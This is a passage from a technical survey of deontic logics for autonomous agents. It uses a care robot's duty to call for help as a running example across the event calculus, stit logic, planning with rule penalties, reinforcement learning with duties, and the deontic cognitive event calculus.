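According to the axiom for HoldsAt, a fluent holds if an earlier event started it and no event since then has stopped it. A similar axiom covers fluents that hold from the beginning. This persistence is called the principle of inertia. If the user falls at minute 0 and nobody helps them up, they are still on the floor at minute 10, and the designer need not write a rule for every event that leaves them there. Because the inequalities are strict, a fluent does not yet hold at the instant of the event that starts it, but still holds at the instant of the event that stops it.

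The axioms alone do not determine what holds after a series of events. In a standard example that Shanahan uses, someone loads a gun, sneezes and then shoots. The description does not specify that the gun stays loaded after a sneeze, so classical logic allows a model in which the sneeze unloads it and the victim survives. It also allows models with events that are missing from the description. The event calculus therefore assumes by default that the narrative lists every relevant event and that the rules list every effect. Shanahan implements this assumption with circumscription, which makes Happens, Initiates and Terminates true of as few things as the premises allow.

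The result is a non-monotonic logic, since adding an event to the narrative can invalidate an earlier conclusion. It also removes a difficulty that classical logic had with exceptions. The robot can now infer that the user has not refused help if the narrative contains no refusal. But this inference is only as reliable as the narrative. If the robot's microphone is broken, it will infer that the user has not refused help even when the user is telling it to put the phone down.

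Most of what follows uses the calculus to work forwards from events to fluents, although it also supports abduction.

### Powers, permissions and sanctions

If a duty is a fluent, the same axioms determine when it starts and stops. In 1999, Rafael Hernández Marín and Giovanni Sartor formalised legal norms in the event calculus, and Alexander Artikis and Marek Sergot later used it to specify the rules of groups of software agents. In *Reasoning About Commitments in the Event Calculus* (2003), one party owes a duty to another, and actions can create, fulfil or cancel it. This suits the care robot, whose duty to call ends if the user refuses help.

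Artikis and Pitt, in *Engineering Norm-Governed Systems*, illustrate the method with a committee vote. The chair opens a ballot on a motion, the members vote, and the chair closes the ballot and declares the result. They represent obligation, permission and institutional power as separate fluents. Institutional power is the ability to create an official fact by performing an action in a certain role. The chair can close the ballot by saying that it is closed, but a spectator who says the same words changes nothing.

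The chair has the power to close the ballot at any time during the vote, but is permitted to do so only after more than ten units of time have passed. If the chair closes it too early, the ballot is still closed, and a sanction against the chair begins. Without a separate fluent for power, the specification would have to treat the early closing either as proper or as something that never happened. As in the rules of order on which the example is based, the sanction leads to a penalty only if someone objects.

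Artikis and Pitt run their specification on a short narrative with three voters. One votes for the motion and two vote against it, but one of the two then revokes that vote and votes in favour. After the ballot closes at two votes to one, the program derives that the chair is obliged to declare the motion carried. The chair instead declares it not carried, and the program's output then shows a sanction against the chair.

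In this specification, the program works out at each moment whether the duty to declare the motion carried holds, using other fluents such as the vote count. An event can instead start a duty, which then persists by inertia. For the care robot, the two methods give different results. If the duty to call holds whenever the user is on the floor, it ends when the user gets up, even if the robot never called. If the fall starts the duty and only a call or a refusal ends it, the robot must still call after the user has got up. The English rule is compatible with both methods, but a user who has got up may still have a head injury, so the worked example below uses the second.

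### The floor rule minute by minute

Let *floor* stand for "the user is on the floor", *due* for "the robot is obliged to call", and *violated* for "the robot has missed the deadline". As an illustration, a designer could write the floor rule like this:

- Initiates(fall, floor, t)
- Initiates(fall, due, t)
- Terminates(call, due, t)
- Terminates(refuse, due, t)
- Happens(deadline, t + 4) ← Happens(fall, t)
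- Initiates(deadline, violated, t) ← HoldsAt(due, t) ∧ ¬Happens(call, t)

The deadline is an event like any other, except that the fall determines when it occurs. The stricter reading of "unless the user refuses" would need another rule, under which the refusal starts a prohibition on calling.

In both of the following histories, the user falls at minute 0, does not refuse help and stays on the floor. In history A the robot calls at minute 3. In history B it has not called by the end of the table.

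| Minute | Events in A | What holds in A | Events in B | What holds in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | fall | none of the three | fall | none of the three |
| 1 | – | floor, due | – | floor, due |
| 2 | – | floor, due | – | floor, due |
| 3 | call | floor, due | – | floor, due |
| 4 | deadline | floor | deadline | floor, due |
| 5 | – | floor | – | floor, due, violated |

In history A, *due* still holds at minute 3 because an event takes effect only after the instant at which it occurs. By minute 4, the call lies between the fall and the present, so *due* is clipped and the deadline has no effect. In history B, nothing has clipped *due* by minute 4 and no call occurs then, so the deadline starts *violated*, which holds from then on.

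The duty in history B outlasts its deadline, since no rule ends it there. If the robot calls at minute 6, *due* stops but *violated* remains. The defeasible rules in the previous section left open whether the robot should still call late, but here the designer can settle it with one line. Adding Terminates(deadline, due, t) would make the duty expire at minute 4, so the robot would have broken the rule but would no longer have to call. That would be sensible for a duty to submit a bid before an auction closes, but not for a duty to call about a person lying on the floor.

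Contrary-to-duty obligations need no special treatment either. A rule with the same conditions as the last one above can make the deadline start a duty to alert the carer. In history B this duty holds at minute 5 together with *due* and *violated*, without contradiction, because all three are fluents. If the carer asks why the alert came, the program can cite the fall at minute 0 and the lack of a call by minute 4.

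Events at minute 0 are harder to handle. Hashmi, Governatori and Wynn, in *Modeling Obligations with Event-Calculus*, object that in the usual axioms a duty always starts one instant after the event that triggers it, whereas the duty to take off your shoes applies the moment you enter a mosque. For the care robot, this delay can produce a false violation. Suppose the robot reacts so fast that the fall and the call both happen in minute 0. The call is then not strictly between the fall and any later time, so it does not clip *due*. The duty still starts, and at minute 4 the program reports a violation even though the robot called immediately. Artikis and Pitt's version of the axioms avoids this because it also counts a terminating event at the same instant as the initiating one.

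Hashmi and colleagues replace Initiates with a trigger event that carries an explicit delay, which may be zero, and HoldsAt with a separate predicate for duties. They then distinguish three kinds of duty by what counts as compliance:

| Kind of duty | The agent must comply | Example |
|---|---|---|
| punctual | at the single instant when the duty is in force | acknowledge a complaint made by telephone |
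| achievement | at least once before the deadline | call emergency support within four minutes |
| maintenance | at every instant while the duty is in force | monitor a patient's blood pressure during surgery |

The telephone example comes from an Australian code that requires telecommunications companies to acknowledge a complaint immediately if it arrives by telephone and within two working days if it arrives by email. Whether an achievement duty has been violated can be established only at the deadline, whereas a maintenance duty is violated the first time it is not met.

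An achievement duty is preemptive if the agent can fulfil it before it comes into force. For example, if the robot called about smoke a minute before the user fell, the designer must decide whether that call also fulfils the duty triggered by the fall. A duty is perdurant if it stays in force after it is violated, as *due* does in history B. A violation is an event in this system, so it can trigger a compensating duty. The designer can choose whether making up for a missed compensation also makes up for the original violation.

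This classification is a useful checklist for anyone writing rules with deadlines, in any logic. The axioms were less well tested when the paper appeared in 2014. It contained only a sketch of a correctness proof, which covered only punctual duties, and an implementation was still in progress.

### Watching a live stream

A designer cannot always prove in advance that a system will comply. Montali, Maggi and colleagues point out in *Monitoring Business Constraints with the Event Calculus* that large business processes combine software with human actors and have parts that change independently. In such cases, a program has to monitor events and report violations as they occur.

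The axioms above work poorly for this if a program applies them naively. To find out whether a fluent holds now, the program may have to search every earlier event for one that started the fluent, then search again for one that stopped it. In a busy system, the narrative keeps growing, so these searches take longer and longer. Querying one time point after another also repeats most of the work.

The Run-Time Event Calculus (RTEC), a version of the event calculus for streams of data, computes intervals instead of single points. *LLMs for Executable Multi-Agent System Specification Generation* (Kouvaras, Mantenoglou and Artikis, 2026) describes RTEC and uses it as the target language for rules that language models write. RTEC's central predicate, holdsFor(F = V, I), gives the list I of maximal intervals during which fluent F has value V. An interval is maximal if it cannot be extended in either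 direction. In history A, *due* has a single maximal interval, from just after minute 0 to minute 3.

RTEC has two kinds of fluent. A simple fluent, such as *due*, has rules for when it starts and stops, and it persists in between by inertia. A statically determined fluent has a rule that computes its intervals from those of other fluents by union, intersection or subtraction. In an example from Kouvaras and colleagues, a concession in a formal debate is open to objection when it is proper but not timely. RTEC takes the intervals in which the concession is proper and removes those in which it is timely.

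The same operation would help the care robot recognise when a fallen user is alone. Suppose the user is on the floor from minute 0 to minute 20 and a carer is in the room from minute 8 to minute 15. Subtracting the second interval from the first leaves two intervals when the user is alone, 0 to 8 and 15 to 20. With only simple fluents, the designer would need separate rules for the fall, the carer's arrival and departure, and the user getting up, and would have to get all their combinations right.

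Fluents in RTEC can also have values other than true and false, and a fluent never has two values at once. A designer could therefore represent the duty to call as a fluent with the values "pending", "met" and "overdue", and RTEC would end one value whenever another began.

To keep up with a stream, RTEC considers only events in a recent time window and stores intermediate results to avoid recomputing them. Kouvaras and colleagues report that it is faster than several other event-calculus systems. It can also handle events that arrive late, as often happens over a network. If the robot calls at minute 3 but the telephone log reaches the monitor only at minute 5, the monitor will derive a violation and then have to withdraw it. Anyone who acts on such reports, such as by imposing a fine, should wait until late messages have had time to arrive.

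### Duties on branching futures

A monitor follows one course of events, but a robot choosing what to do must compare several. The situation calculus, a logic John McCarthy proposed in 1963, suits this task. A situation is a finite sequence of actions from a starting point S₀, and do(a, s) is the situation that results from doing action a in situation s. Different actions lead to different situations, so the possible futures form a tree.

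*Obligation-Producing Actions in Situation Calculus* (Kalala, Kiringa and Yeap, June 2026) shows how to add the ideal worlds of standard deontic logic to this tree. It introduces a relation O(s′, s), which means that s′ is ideal from the standpoint of s, and defines obligation as before. The relation is a fluent, so actions can change which situations count as ideal and thereby create or end duties.

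Their example is an employee at a locked door. Unlocking the door produces an obligation to get it locked again. Locking it ends that obligation and produces another, to notify the manager, which ends when the employee does so. The main theorem has three parts: an obligation-producing action creates its obligation, the obligation persists until an action brings about what it requires, and it then ends. A program can check a claim about a later situation by regression, which turns the claim step by step into one about the initial situation, S₀.

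This approach lets duties begin and end while keeping the old definition of obligation, but it also keeps some of the old problems. Inheritance still holds, so a duty to lock the door implies a duty to lock it or burn it down. The employee's duty to lock up also has no deadline. Kalala and colleagues leave violations and contrary-to-duty obligations to future work, so a robot using their system would have no rule for what to do after a missed call.

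An earlier approach is strongest at handling violations. In *Dyadic Obligations over Complex Actions as Deontic Constraints in the Situation Calculus* (2020), Claßen and Delgrande attached duties to actions instead of to states of the world. A rule δ ⇒ γ means that an agent committed to doing δ ought to do γ. Both δ and γ can be complex actions, built from simpler ones by choice, negation and joint performance, and an action can have aspects such as "gently". The method uses a set of rules to rank each possible course of action, where 0 is the best rank.

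For the gentle murderer, not killing has rank 0, killing gently has rank 1 and killing in any other way has rank 2. Chisholm's example needs rules about order, such as "if you are going to help, tell them immediately before". The resulting ranks are:

| Rank | What the agent does |
|---|---|
| 0 | tells the neighbours, then helps |
| 1 | does not tell them |
| 2 | tells them, then does not help |

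No contradiction arises, but the middle row is too coarse because it covers both an agent that goes to help without telling the neighbours and one that neither tells them nor goes. An agent that forgot to tell them therefore has no reason left to go, although the rule that it ought to help did not depend on telling them. The previous section's ranking of the same example distinguished these cases.

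Exceptions cause the same trouble as in dyadic logic. Claßen and Delgrande point out that, in their system, a rule against eating with your hands, with an exception for pizza, implies that you generally ought not to eat pizza. They attribute this to their ranking method, which logicians designed for reasoning about what is normal, and suggest replacing it.

The method is useful in practice because a program can convert the rules into a single numerical fluent. Its value is 0 in S₀. Each action adds a number that reflects how bad the action is in the circumstances, and no later action lowers the total. An ordinary planner, with no support for deontic logic, can then look for the plan with the lowest total. The conversion works only under certain conditions. The simplest way to meet them is to write rules that mention no fluents, but this would exclude a rule that applies only while the user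 is on the floor.

### Planning to break a rule

Some agents have to decide whether to comply with an obligation. *Normative KGP Agents*, by Sadri, Stathis and Toni, gives the example of John, who has £600, wants a new computer for £500 and has just received a parking fine of £150. He cannot afford both. The agents in the paper resolve such conflicts with priority rules, so a socially responsible John pays the fine and perhaps buys a cheaper hard disk, while an irresponsible John buys the computer. These rules determine which goal the agent pursues, but they do not measure how serious a violation is.

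*Autonomous Agents and Policy Compliance* (Tummala and Inclezan, December 2025) argues that an agent on a rescue mission may be able to reach its goal only by breaking some rules, and should then incur the smallest penalty it can. In the paper's framework, the agent's policy is a list of labelled rules about which actions it is permitted or obliged to perform. The designer assigns penalty points to each rule, and a solver searches for the best plan. The solver also records which rules the plan breaks and at which steps, so the agent can explain its total penalty.

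The designer chooses between two modes. In non-emergency mode, the agent first minimises penalties and then travel time, and in emergency mode it does the reverse. The main illustration is a self-driving car in a small street grid, with penalties from 1 to 3 points:

| Mode | Plan | Penalty points | Time units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency | enters a "Do not enter" street and speeds on every stretch | 15 | 30 |
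| Non-emergency | takes a longer route and stops for a school bus | 0 | 67 |

If plans were judged by penalty points alone, a sufficiently urgent trip could justify running someone over. Tummala and Inclezan give a much higher penalty, such as 50 points, for violating rules about pedestrians and school buses, and add a hard constraint that excludes any plan with such a violation. In one test, pedestrians are crossing on the car's route. An earlier planner by Harders and Inclezan drives on in its risky mode, which ignores all rules, while the new planner stops even in emergency mode.

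The same test shows that the car's behaviour depends heavily on which rules the designer marks as protecting people. The new planner's car reaches the pedestrians at 85 miles per hour on a road with a limit of 25, stops, then continues at 45 where the limit is 15. Speeding adds at most 3 penalty points, and in emergency mode any time saved outweighs any number of ordinary points. Another mode, which the paper mentions only briefly, seems more suitable for most robots. It sets an upper limit on the total time and minimises penalties within it, which is roughly what we would want from a care robot with four minutes to act.

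Planning also takes time. In a domain of nine connected rooms, the framework found each plan in under half a second, faster than the earlier planner. In the traffic domain, it took about four to six seconds with six speeds to choose from, and 13 to 19 seconds in three harder scenarios with eleven speeds. The earlier planner took less than two seconds. The framework's delays in this domain would be too long for a car in traffic, though a robot with minutes to spare could wait.

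### Labels without a logic

The main objection to treating obligations as fluents is that the event calculus supplies only a logic of time, so "obliged" becomes a mere label. If the designer of the floor rule renamed *due* to *purple*, the program would derive the same results. The calculus also allows a duty to call and a duty not to call to hold at the same time. If the designer represents the duty to call and tell the user as a single fluent, it does not imply a duty to call.

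The reply is that designers can add the inferences they want and leave out the rest. The policy language that Tummala and Inclezan use, for example, does not assume that a lack of permission to do something amounts to a duty not to do it. A designer who wants the two to be equivalent can add a pair of rules, where e is any action:

- ¬permitted(e) if obl(¬e)
- obl(¬e) if ¬permitted(e)

A similar rule could derive the duty to call from the duty to call and tell the user. The freedom to choose such rules is valuable because many paradoxes come from inferences that standard deontic logic makes automatically. The robot can make the inference about calling without also making the one about mailing or burning a letter. Sadri and colleagues also object on practical grounds that much of the formal work on obligation can serve only as a guide to programmers, because it ignores how an agent would compute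 with these concepts while it operates.

But the designer has to foresee which inferences the robot will need, and the program gives no error message if one is missing. Without the two rules above, a policy can imply both that the agent must perform an action and that it has no permission to do so, and the program will accept this as consistent. Adding the rules does not resolve the conflict, but it turns it into a duty to act and a duty not to act, a pair that the designer can search for with a program before the robot goes into service.

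## What an agent ought to bring about: logics of choice

If a care robot's user is lying on the floor, it ought to be that someone helps. The duty could belong to the robot, a human carer, or both together. Standard deontic logic cannot distinguish these cases, because Op applies to a state of affairs and includes no agent. A designer usually needs a more specific statement, such as "the robot ought to see to it that the user gets help".

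In *Algorithmic Ethics*, Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2021) use stit logic, short for "sees to it that", to separate four statements that are easy to confuse: a car will change lanes, it can change lanes, it sees to it that it changes lanes, and it ought to change lanes. A car that skids on a wet road will change lanes without seeing to it. A car that ought to change lanes may fail to, or may be unable to. According to van Berkel (2023), in *A Logical Analysis of Normative Reasoning*, Nuel Belnap and Michael Perloff introduced stit logic in 1988, and the philosopher John Horty gave its theory of duty the first extensive treatment in a 2001 book.

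### Moments, histories and choices

Stit logic represents time as a tree that branches towards the future. A moment is a point in the tree, and a history is a complete path through it, meaning one way that everything could go. An agent rules out some histories by acting, so a choice is the set of histories that are still possible once the agent has made it.

The formula [r]p means "the robot sees to it that p". It is true if p holds in every history that the robot's choice leaves open. Suppose the robot calls for an ambulance, which may or may not arrive within ten minutes, depending on traffic. The choice to call leaves open histories of both kinds, so the robot sees to it that someone calls, but not that the ambulance arrives within ten minutes.

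Agents that choose at the same moment must be independent, meaning that every combination of their choices is possible. An agent also cannot choose now between histories that separate only later.

Oddly, this definition implies that the robot sees to it that two and two make four, because whatever is true in all histories is true in those the robot leaves open. Logicians therefore also use a "deliberative" version, which adds the requirement that p could have turned out false.

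### Horty's dominance rule

Horty derives an agent's duties by giving every history a number for its value and comparing the agent's choices. When the other agents' actions are held fixed, one choice is at least as good as another if every history it allows is worth at least as much as every history the other allows. The first choice dominates the second if this is true whatever the other agents do, and the reverse is not. The agent ought to see to it that p if every undominated choice guarantees p.

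As an illustration, suppose the user has fallen. The carer lives next door and would arrive before an ambulance, but only if her phone is on. Each combination of choices leads to a single history with the value shown:

| Robot's choice | Carer has her phone on | Carer has her phone off |
|---|---|---|
| calls emergency support | 6 | 6 |
| messages the carer | 9 | 2 |
| waits | 0 | 0 |

Calling and messaging both dominate waiting. Neither dominates the other, because messaging is better if the phone is on and calling is better if it is off. The robot ought to see to it that someone hears about the fall, because both undominated choices guarantee this. It has no duty to call and no duty to message.

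The table also shows how "ought to be" and "ought to do" can differ. In the best history, worth 9, the robot messages the carer. If we treat this as the only ideal world, it ought to be that the robot messages her. But the robot cannot make sure her phone is on, and a message to a phone that is off leads to an outcome worth only 2.

If the carer asks why the robot called emergency support instead of messaging her, the table provides a contrastive explanation, which is that messaging would have been worse if her phone had been off. This does not show that the robot had to call. If the designer raised the value of calling to 9 when the phone is on, calling would dominate messaging and become a duty, but the explanation would then be only as good as the reasons for choosing that value.

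Horty's rule entails a version of the principle that "ought" implies "can". An agent with finitely many choices always has at least one undominated choice, so some available choice guarantees whatever it ought to bring about. If the phone line is down, the robot has no duty to call. Philosophers disagree about what "can" should mean here. In *The Varieties of Ought-Implies-Can and Deontic STIT Logic*, van Berkel and Lyon (2021) observe that most readings in the literature are weaker or stronger than the one that traditional deontic stit implies.

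To handle contrary-to-duty obligations, Horty adds a conditional duty, which compares only the histories in which the condition holds. *Deontic Logic for Normative Autonomous Systems* (Shea-Blymyer, 2021) applies it to the holiday cottages that must have no fence or, failing that, a white one. If having no fence is worth 9, a white fence 8 and any other fence 7, the owner ought to have no fence, and ought to have a white one if there is a fence. However, this works only while the owner can still avoid having a fence. Once it is settled that there will be a fence, having one counts as obligatory, as in Kowalski and Satoh's system, and the original ban disappears.

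### Duties that no agent can fulfil alone

Doing one's duty under the dominance rule can leave everyone worse off. Shea-Blymyer's survey describes a game in which one agent has two left shoes and the other has two right shoes. Each decides independently how many to give away, and a matching pair is worth more than two odd shoes. In a close relative of Horty's logic, each agent has its own values. The table gives the first agent's value, then the second's:

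| | Second gives 0 | Second gives 1 | Second gives 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First gives 0 | 2, 2 | 4, 1 | 6, 0 |
| First gives 1 | 1, 4 | 3, 3 | 4, 1 |
| First gives 2 | 0, 6 | 1, 4 | 2, 2 |

Giving nothing is best for each agent whatever the other does, so both ought to keep their shoes, and each ends up with 2. If both had violated this duty by giving away one shoe, each would have had 3. A designer who gives several robots separate values should check for such cases, because each robot could correctly prove that it did its duty.

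Stit logic can also assign a duty to a group. If two cyclists are approaching each other, neither alone can guarantee that they will not collide, but together they can, so the duty to avoid a collision belongs to the pair. Neither cyclist has an individual duty until someone adds a rule such as "keep left".

### Searching for a proof or a counter-model

Konstantine Arkoudas, Selmer Bringsjord and Paul Bello brought Horty's logic into machine ethics in 2005. They encoded a proof system for it in Athena, a language for writing and checking proofs, so that a computer could verify a proof about what a robot ought to do. According to Shea-Blymyer's survey, they used a simplified version without time or conditional duties, which the logician Yuko Murakami had argued was essentially standard deontic logic, with the same paradoxes.

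In *Proof Theory and Decision Procedures for Deontic STIT Logics*, Lyon and van Berkel (2024) give a procedure that ensures a search for a proof always stops, constructs explicit proofs automatically, and offers an explanation when a search fails. They note that the 2005 work did none of these. The procedure uses models of a single moment that mark which choices an agent ought to make, so it needs no numerical values.

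The procedure tries to build a situation in which the formula is false. If every attempt ends in a contradiction, the record of the attempts yields a proof. If an attempt succeeds, it produces a finite counter-model, a situation where the premises hold but the supposed duty does not.

In the main example, Yara has promised to return a hammer to her friend Kai before noon. She can walk, and walking would get her there on time. It does not follow that she ought to walk, because the search finds a counter-model with an ideal choice in which Yara arrives before noon without walking.

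The answer changes if walking is the only way to arrive on time. Let n stand for "Yara arrives before noon", f for "Yara goes on foot" and ⊗ for "Yara ought to see to it that". The premises are ⊗n and □(n → f), where □ again means "it is settled that". The search then goes as follows:

1. Suppose ⊗f is false. Then there is an ideal outcome u in which Yara does not go on foot.
2. Since ⊗n is true, she arrives before noon in u.
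3. Since □(n → f) is true, she goes on foot in u, which contradicts step 1.

So ⊗f follows, and the steps show why: she promised to be there by noon, and there is no other way to keep that promise.

A counter-model is a weaker explanation than it may seem. Lyon and van Berkel suggest that Yara could perhaps take the bus, but no premise mentions a bus. The counter-model shows only that the premises do not rule out another way to get there. This is still useful to a designer, who can check whether the counter-model describes a real possibility. If it does not, a premise is missing.

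The same procedure can check whether a planned action complies with the rules, by testing whether the rules and facts imply a duty not to do it. Testing whether the action is consistent with the rules is not enough, because a cyclist's duty to ride on the left is logically consistent with her riding on the right. The procedure can also check whether an agent can fulfil all its duties together. If Yara has also promised to collect a package, and cannot do both before the post office closes at noon, the program derives a contradiction. This shows that her promises conflict but does not determine which one she should break.

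With several agents and a limit on their choices, the search might never stop, because each new outcome that the program adds to its model can require another. Lyon and van Berkel prevent this by detecting when a new outcome repeats the relevant formulas of an earlier one. They prove that the search then always ends with a correct answer, but they had not written a theorem prover based on it when the paper appeared. Their logic also does not represent time or conditional duties, and they consider its proofs and counter-models suitable explanations for experts rather than laypeople.

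### Checking a car's duties

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas first applied Horty's logic to Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of rules that Intel's Mobileye division developed for self-driving cars. They formalised four of the six rules and left out the other two as too vague, including "be careful of areas with limited visibility".

Even simple rules had to be formalized with care. The rule "right-of-way is given, not taken" seems to mean that a car ought to see to it that either it does not proceed or everyone has given way to it. On this reading, a car that is sliding on a wet road and cannot avoid proceeding ought to see to it that everyone else gives way. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas replaced this reading with a duty not to proceed unless the car has the right of way.

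Shea-Blymyer and Abbas also found a problem in the rules themselves. Under the Mobileye proposal, a car is responsible only for accidents between itself and another car. They interpret this as allowing a car to refrain from refraining from helping to cause an accident between two others, for instance by braking repeatedly. In the deliberative version of stit, refraining from refraining is equivalent to doing, so under this interpretation the rules allow the car to help cause the accident. This result gives the rule-makers a specific case to exclude.

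They then wrote a program that checks whether a controller has a given duty. It takes a model of the controller in which each transition has a weight, and works in three steps:

1. For each available action, it computes the best and worst total value that could follow.
2. It discards an action if its best value is below another action's worst.
3. It checks whether all the remaining actions guarantee what the duty requires.

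They tested the program on a published controller for entering and leaving a highway. Another driver could always hit the car, so it had no duty to see to it that it never collides, except in the state where it had safely stayed off the highway. They then modified the model so that a collision required both cars to behave badly, and gave yielding a high weight. At the point where the cars could collide, the car then had a duty to avoid a collision in the next step. When they changed the weights so that not yielding was optimal, the car lost this duty and gained a permission to drive aggressively.

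This warning is useful to an engineer adjusting weights, but the program checks which duties the car has, not whether it fulfils them. A car that always takes an optimal action fulfils all its duties by definition, whatever the weights. If we tell a passenger that such a car yielded because it ought to, we are only repeating that yielding had the highest value.

### Duties for learned policies

Many robots try to maximise a reward by learning, through trial and error, a policy that assigns an action to each state. Their actions often have uncertain effects, so dominance is too demanding a test. In *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2024) instead compare choices by expected value, the average weighted by probability. In the earlier table, if the carer's phone is on with probability x, messaging has an expected value of 2 + 7x, so calling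 is better whenever x is below 4/7. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas also define strategic duties, which depend on what the agent's best policy guarantees over time, not just on its next action.

Their main example is a drone that carries biohazardous material to a hospital in high wind. Each move succeeds with a probability of 70%, and the reward favours the shortest route, which goes over a playground. The designers require the drone to avoid the playground with a probability of at least 75%. Their most successful method changes the policy to make compliance more likely when its probability is below this threshold, and to increase the reward when it is above. This keeps the probability close to the threshold and lowers the expected reward from 142 to just under 120. Anyone who asks why the drone did not take the shortest route can learn the rule and how much expected reward was lost by following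 it.

In a larger test, they checked duties in a model of a cart balancing a pole, with 50,000 states and over three million transitions. Each of the seven results they list took between 20 and 25 seconds, which is fast enough for checking a design but too slow for making a decision in traffic.

By the logic's definition, however, the drone has no duty to avoid the playground. Its duties are what its reward-maximising policy guarantees, and that policy takes it over the playground. Changing the drone's policy so that it avoids the playground does not change the reward, so the drone still has no duty to avoid it, and the designers have in effect imposed the rule from outside.

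Makarova and Abbas (2025), in *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, address this by distinguishing two rewards. The explicit reward represents the mission, such as finishing a care robot's morning tasks quickly. The implicit reward corresponds to the duty, and might favour serving breakfast after the shower. The designer writes the duty as a formula, and the algorithm searches for the policy with the highest mission reward among those that satisfy it. They prove that the algorithm reaches a local optimum, though a better policy may exist elsewhere. The method does not yet handle conflicting norms, and it treats all other agents as part of an uncertain environment.

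In some of the 2024 tests on small grids, a filter served as a guardrail, blocking forbidden actions while the agent learned to maximise its reward. When the researchers evaluated the policy without the filter, the agent complied with the rule less than 20% of the time on average. The rule had not become part of the policy, so an explanation of the agent's compliance during training should cite the filter.

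### What the agent knows and intends

Under Horty's rule, what an agent ought to do does not depend on what it knows. Suppose paramedics are at the door and the robot must enter a four-digit code that nobody has told it. One of the 10,000 possible entries opens the door, and the outcome is much better if the door opens. The correct entry dominates all the others, so the robot ought to see to it that the door opens. If it guesses wrong, it violates this duty, though few people would blame it.

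*A Logic of Objective and Subjective Oughts (full paper with proofs)* (2019) addresses such puzzles by separating what an agent ought to do given the facts from what it ought to do given its knowledge. *A Deontic Stit Logic Based on Beliefs and Expected Utility* (Ramírez Abarca and Broersen, 2021) adds probabilistic beliefs and defines a duty as what maximises expected value according to those beliefs. These additions make the duties more reasonable, but the designer must then specify the robot's knowledge or beliefs as well as the values.

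Basic stit logic does not represent intentions. Suppose it is settled that the dog barks whenever the robot makes a call. A robot that calls then also sees to it that the dog barks, and if it ought to call, it also ought to see to it that the dog barks. The same is true in the deliberative version, which requires that the outcome was avoidable, because the dog would have stayed quiet if the robot had not called. The formula is the same whether the robot called to get help, with the barking as a side effect, or called in order to make the dog bark.

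## Adding belief and intention: the deontic cognitive event calculus

A doctor gives a dying patient a large dose of painkiller to relieve the pain, knowing it may also shorten the patient's life. Another doctor gives the same dose to kill the patient. Both cases have the same record of events and the same stit formula for what each doctor sees to, but many people would condemn only the doctor who meant to kill.

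The doctrine of double effect accounts for this judgement. It permits an action with both good and bad effects if the agent neither intends the harm nor uses it to bring about the good, and the good significantly outweighs the harm. *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect* (Govindarajulu and Bringsjord, 2017) points to the doctrine's role in many legal systems and to experiments in which people's choices in moral dilemmas followed it, whatever their background. To apply the doctrine, a robot needs a logic that can express what an agent intends.

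The deontic cognitive event calculus adds operators for obligation, belief, knowledge and intention to the event calculus. It comes from the Rensselaer AI and Reasoning (RAIR) Lab in New York State. Arkoudas and Bringsjord published the first logic of this family in 2008 to model the false-belief task, a psychological test of whether a child understands that other people can be wrong. That version had no operator for obligation.

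### Why belief cannot be a fluent

An engineer might try to manage without new operators by adding a fluent for "the robot believes that the user is on the floor". The RAIR Lab, in *The Deontic Cognitive Event Calculus*, explains why this fails. Ordinary logic lets us replace one name with another name for the same thing, and inside a belief this can turn a truth into a falsehood. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord give an example about knowledge:

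1. The detective knows that the owner of the knife is the killer (premise)
2. The detective does not know that Moe is the killer (premise)
3. Moe is the owner of the knife (premise)
4. The detective knows that Moe is the killer (from lines 1 and 3, by substitution)

Lines 2 and 4 contradict each other, although nothing is wrong with the premises. Logicians call a context intensional (with an s) if substitution can fail in it. The contents of beliefs, desires and intentions are all such contexts, so the calculus treats these attitudes as modal operators, like O in standard deontic logic, and blocks substitution inside them.

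### Sorts, operators and rules

Every term in the calculus has a sort, or type, so a program can reject a formula in which a moment of time performs an action. The event calculus supplies the sorts Event, Moment and Fluent, as well as the formulas for what events start and stop. The new sorts are Agent, ActionType (a kind of action, such as calling) and Action (a particular agent performing that kind of action). The formula happens(action(robot, call), 3) means that the robot calls at minute 3.

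The operators take an agent, a time and a formula:

| Formula | Reading |
|---|---|
| K(a, t, φ) | a knows at t that φ |
| B(a, t, φ) | a believes at t that φ |
| P(a, t, φ) | a perceives at t that φ |
| D(a, t, φ) | a desires at t that φ |
| I(a, t, φ) | a intends at t that φ |
| S(a, b, t, φ) | a tells b at t that φ |
| C(t, φ) | φ is common knowledge at t |
| O(a, t, φ, χ) | at t, if φ, then a ought to bring it about that χ |

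Operators can nest. For example, the formula B(daughter, 5, K(robot, 3, Holds(floor, 3))) means that at minute 5 the daughter believes the robot knew at minute 3 that the user was on the floor. A robot that can prove such formulas could consider what the daughter already believes when it answers her.

Inference schemata, which are rules for deriving one formula from others, determine how the operators behave. Three of them are:

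- From K(a, t, φ), infer φ.
- From S(s, h, t, φ), infer B(h, t, B(s, t, φ)).
- From B(a, t, φ), B(a, t, O(a, t, φ, χ)) and O(a, t, φ, χ), infer K(a, t, I(a, t, χ)).

The rule for K means that whatever an agent knows is true. Under the rule for S, if the user tells the robot "I'm fine", the robot concludes only that the user believes this. That seems right, since someone who has just hit their head may be wrong about their condition.

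The rule with O turns duties into intentions. If an agent has a conditional duty, and believes both that it has the duty and that the condition holds, then it knows that it intends to do its duty. This describes an ideal agent, since people often recognise a duty without intending to fulfil it.

The schema for belief is also idealised, because it makes an agent believe everything that follows from its beliefs. The schema carries beliefs forward in time, and no schema in the 2017 paper removes a belief. Suppose the robot believes that the user was on the floor at minute 1, and later realises that what it saw was a coat. It now believes both that the user was on the floor at minute 1 and that the user was not. Since everything follows from a contradiction, the robot then believes everything.

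Govindarajulu and Bringsjord write that their two-place O avoids the usual contradictions of standard deontic logic. One reason is that O appears in only one of the printed schemata, and that schema derives intentions. Because no schema derives one duty from another, Chisholm's and Forrester's contradictions cannot arise. The drawback, as with duties in the event calculus, is that the designer must add a rule for every such inference the robot needs.

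Conflicting duties do not produce a contradiction either, but the agent still has to resolve them. The RAIR Lab built a simulation in which a robot must give health packs to injured soldiers and finds two soldiers but only one pack. Using the calculus, the robot recognises the dilemma and looks for a creative solution, such as dividing the pack. If it finds none, it forces itself to choose rather than freeze and help neither soldier.

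### Double effect, clause by clause

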